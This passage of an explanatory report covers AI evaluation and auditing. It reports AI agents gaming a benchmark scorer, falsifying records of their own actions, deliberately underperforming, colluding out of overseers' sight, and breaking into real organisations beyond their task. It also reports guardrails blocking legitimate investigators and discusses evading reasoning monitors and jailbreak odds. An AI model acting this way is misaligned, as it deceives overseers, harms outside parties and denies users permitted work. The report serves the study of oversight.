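which is comfortably below the company's limit of 1%. If the assistant never suspects a test in ordinary use, its real rate is 2%. More attempts of the same kind would only give the auditor a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

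A model's behaviour can also depend on who seems to be using it. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent user. Krywko reports that the average effects were small, but that the models answered more cautiously, and reasoned longer and more critically, when they seemed to be talking to employees of AI laboratories. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

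Testers have difficulty hiding who they are from an agent that can explore its environment. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

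Awareness of being in a simulation can make a model behave worse as well as better. A model that thinks everything around it is fake may do things it would refuse to do to real people. AISI called simulation awareness the main limitation of its September test of Astra, and it could make the 29.2% figure too high or too low. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute still said the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

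A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly, can make a test of dangerous abilities look reassuring. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A red team trained five models, some of them to underperform on purpose, and a second team tried to identify those but couldn't do so reliably. Further training on as little as one correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved honest models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Because the red team had trained models to sandbag, the results don't show how often ordinary models do it.

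Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, whereas sandbagging makes it look less capable. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the institute found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tried to cheat at least some of the time, by taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests. An evaluator who looks only at the final scores may miss both behaviors and misjudge the model's abilities.

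Testers have several counter-measures, none of them sufficient:

- They can make tests from real work, as OpenAI did with its 54,000 Codex tasks. The tasks look more natural, but they contain few of the rare situations that an attacker would create. OpenAI still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests.
- With white-box access, they can suppress the internal signals that accompany awareness. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model misbehaved more in some cases. The suppression may have other effects on the model, so the new rate isn't automatically the true one.
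- They can read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. This works less well if the model can keep such thoughts out of view. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI says models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, although the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to try, and the risk may be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.
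- For abilities, they can fine-tune the model on the task, provided the developer allows it.

Maurice Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being observed. This avoids much of the problem because the interactions are real. Steinhardt objects that sampling random interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Sampling can check whether a rate measured in a test holds in use, but a company that waits for the first successful attack to appear in its mail will respond too late.

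OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. KPBS, however, quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research as saying there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems don't game their tasks for any very long-term goal. If he is right, test awareness is currently more a source of measurement error than a sign that models are plotting to pass. An auditor would have to check this again for future models.

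### Tools, long sessions and accounts

A test also simplifies the model's surroundings. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old software. A mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. Some of these differences made the attack easier than it would be in a real company, and others may have made it harder. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

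One remedy is to test models against real products. The security company Irregular does this with FrontierCyber, a suite that uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on the suite's easy tasks of 63% for Astra and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Using real products makes the test less artificial, but the attacked product still isn't part of a working company's systems.

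An auditor might test the mail assistant with access only to an inbox, and the company might then connect it to the calendar, the accounts and the customer database. Each new tool adds actions that an injected instruction could trigger. The auditor might also start a fresh session for every attack, while the deployed assistant runs all week and keeps notes. An instruction planted on Monday could take effect on Thursday, and a test with short sessions would miss it.

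With hosted models, the developer can also act against the account. It can limit the number of requests, notice a pattern of suspicious ones and suspend the user. Suppose a jailbreak works on 1% of attempts, and the developer suspends an account after 20. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx18\%$$

for an attacker with one account, but about 87% for an attacker with ten. An auditor whose account is exempt from suspension might make 100 attempts and have a 63% chance. That overstates the danger from the casual attacker and understates it from the organised one. The auditor should therefore say whether the limits were on, and how many accounts a realistic attacker would have.

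Limits and terms of service also determine who can test the deployed system. Uninvited researchers who attack the public version risk having their accounts suspended. Invited testers have permission but often get a special version or account. The configuration most people use can therefore receive the least outside testing.

Deployed safeguards can also fail by blocking legitimate users. When Hugging Face analysed an AI-driven attack on its systems in July 2026, the guardrails of American frontier models blocked its staff. According to Axios, they instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Those guardrails would score well on a test that counted only successful attacks, even though they stopped a victim from using the models to investigate the crime.

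### Tests that reached real organisations

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, which was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym on its own systems with its usual safeguards off. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how slowly OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

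OpenAI was responsible for that environment, and its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI has since said that it can see more of the activity across its research systems, can detect and stop unsafe tests faster, and is working to isolate models more strictly from the internet.

Responsibility was more divided at Anthropic. The company disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and its later assessment covers four incidents. One evaluation partner had built all the evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's released models, a practice Anthropic describes as standard for such tests.

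To check for more cases, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is useful evidence, although Anthropic used its own model to look for its own models' misbehaviour.

AISI also had an incident, while running one security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

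In this case, the institute had given the agents internet access on purpose. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that it had used no network sandbox, and said that with the classifiers off as well, the attacks on real targets did not surprise him at all. His criticism seems right, because the institute wanted to know what the models could do without restraints, and a test like that especially needs other barriers.

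The agents' reasoning also shows why a warning in the prompt is a weak barrier. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent decided that the software-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but apparently treated the developers on it as part of the test.

The institute halted related evaluations, and according to IT Brief UK, further measures include tighter internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of the institute's test design. Its September test of Astra took place entirely in simulation so that it could not harm anyone outside, but the model might recognise the simulation. Testers will probably have to accept some loss of realism. A company can use fake outsiders to test how its mail assistant treats outsiders, since it has no right to experiment on real ones.

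Before a test of this kind, the developer, the evaluator and whoever built the environment should agree in writing who checks the network, who watches the agents and who can stop the run. Otherwise, each could assume that someone else is responsible.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside investigators examine what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out their terms in unusual detail:

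- **Scope.** They agreed seven questions with OpenAI, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark. The effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were out of scope.
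- **Payment.** They took no money from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of its models for free.
- **Publication.** They could describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Their private report to the company had more than 100.
- **Access.** They got about 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the agents' messages, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

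They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking less for the answers than for information about the benchmark's automated scorer, so that they could trick it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent alerted anyone.

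The benchmark contributed to the cheating by including impossible tasks, which led agents to look for ways around the rules. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the permitted route.

The investigation also shows that extra time can give investigators a much fuller record. OpenAI and the investigators had planned two days on site, and two further invitations extended this to six. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during the first visit. After the second visit, they pointed out that they were probably still missing most of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's check found that they had roughly 30% of it. OpenAI then supplied the larger set, which brought the share to a little over 90%. Under the original plan, the public account would have rested on less than a third of the agents' relevant activity.

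In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, wrongly believing that the scorer would read it. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones, and their automated search had missed some that they knew about. The models under test did this without anyone asking, whereas in the Hearsay experiments researchers made the harness write false records.

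Three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model was behind about 5% of the attackers. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but said they might have missed it. A model from another company would have been a useful check, though sending it OpenAI's confidential transcripts might have been difficult to arrange.

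The strongest published objections to such terms were made about a different arrangement, Anthropic's September proposal to let embedded auditors publish while keeping a right to redact sensitive material. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves that right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards expected decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical. On paper, their objection applies even more strongly to OpenAI's terms, which let it redact anything non-public, not just particular kinds of secret.

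The three investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, and the investigators also had future invitations in mind. They marked many of the redactions and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming with data. But they also published much that embarrassed OpenAI, and listed the weaknesses of their own work more fully than most critics could have.

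The limits on scope probably kept more from readers than the redactions did. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report left out the exact prompt it gave the agents, and the outside investigators had not seen that report before publication or checked its claims. They also were not asked to test OpenAI's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, took part in the attack with its cyber classifiers off. Wijk and colleagues thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but customers still have no outside test of whether they would have stopped the attack.
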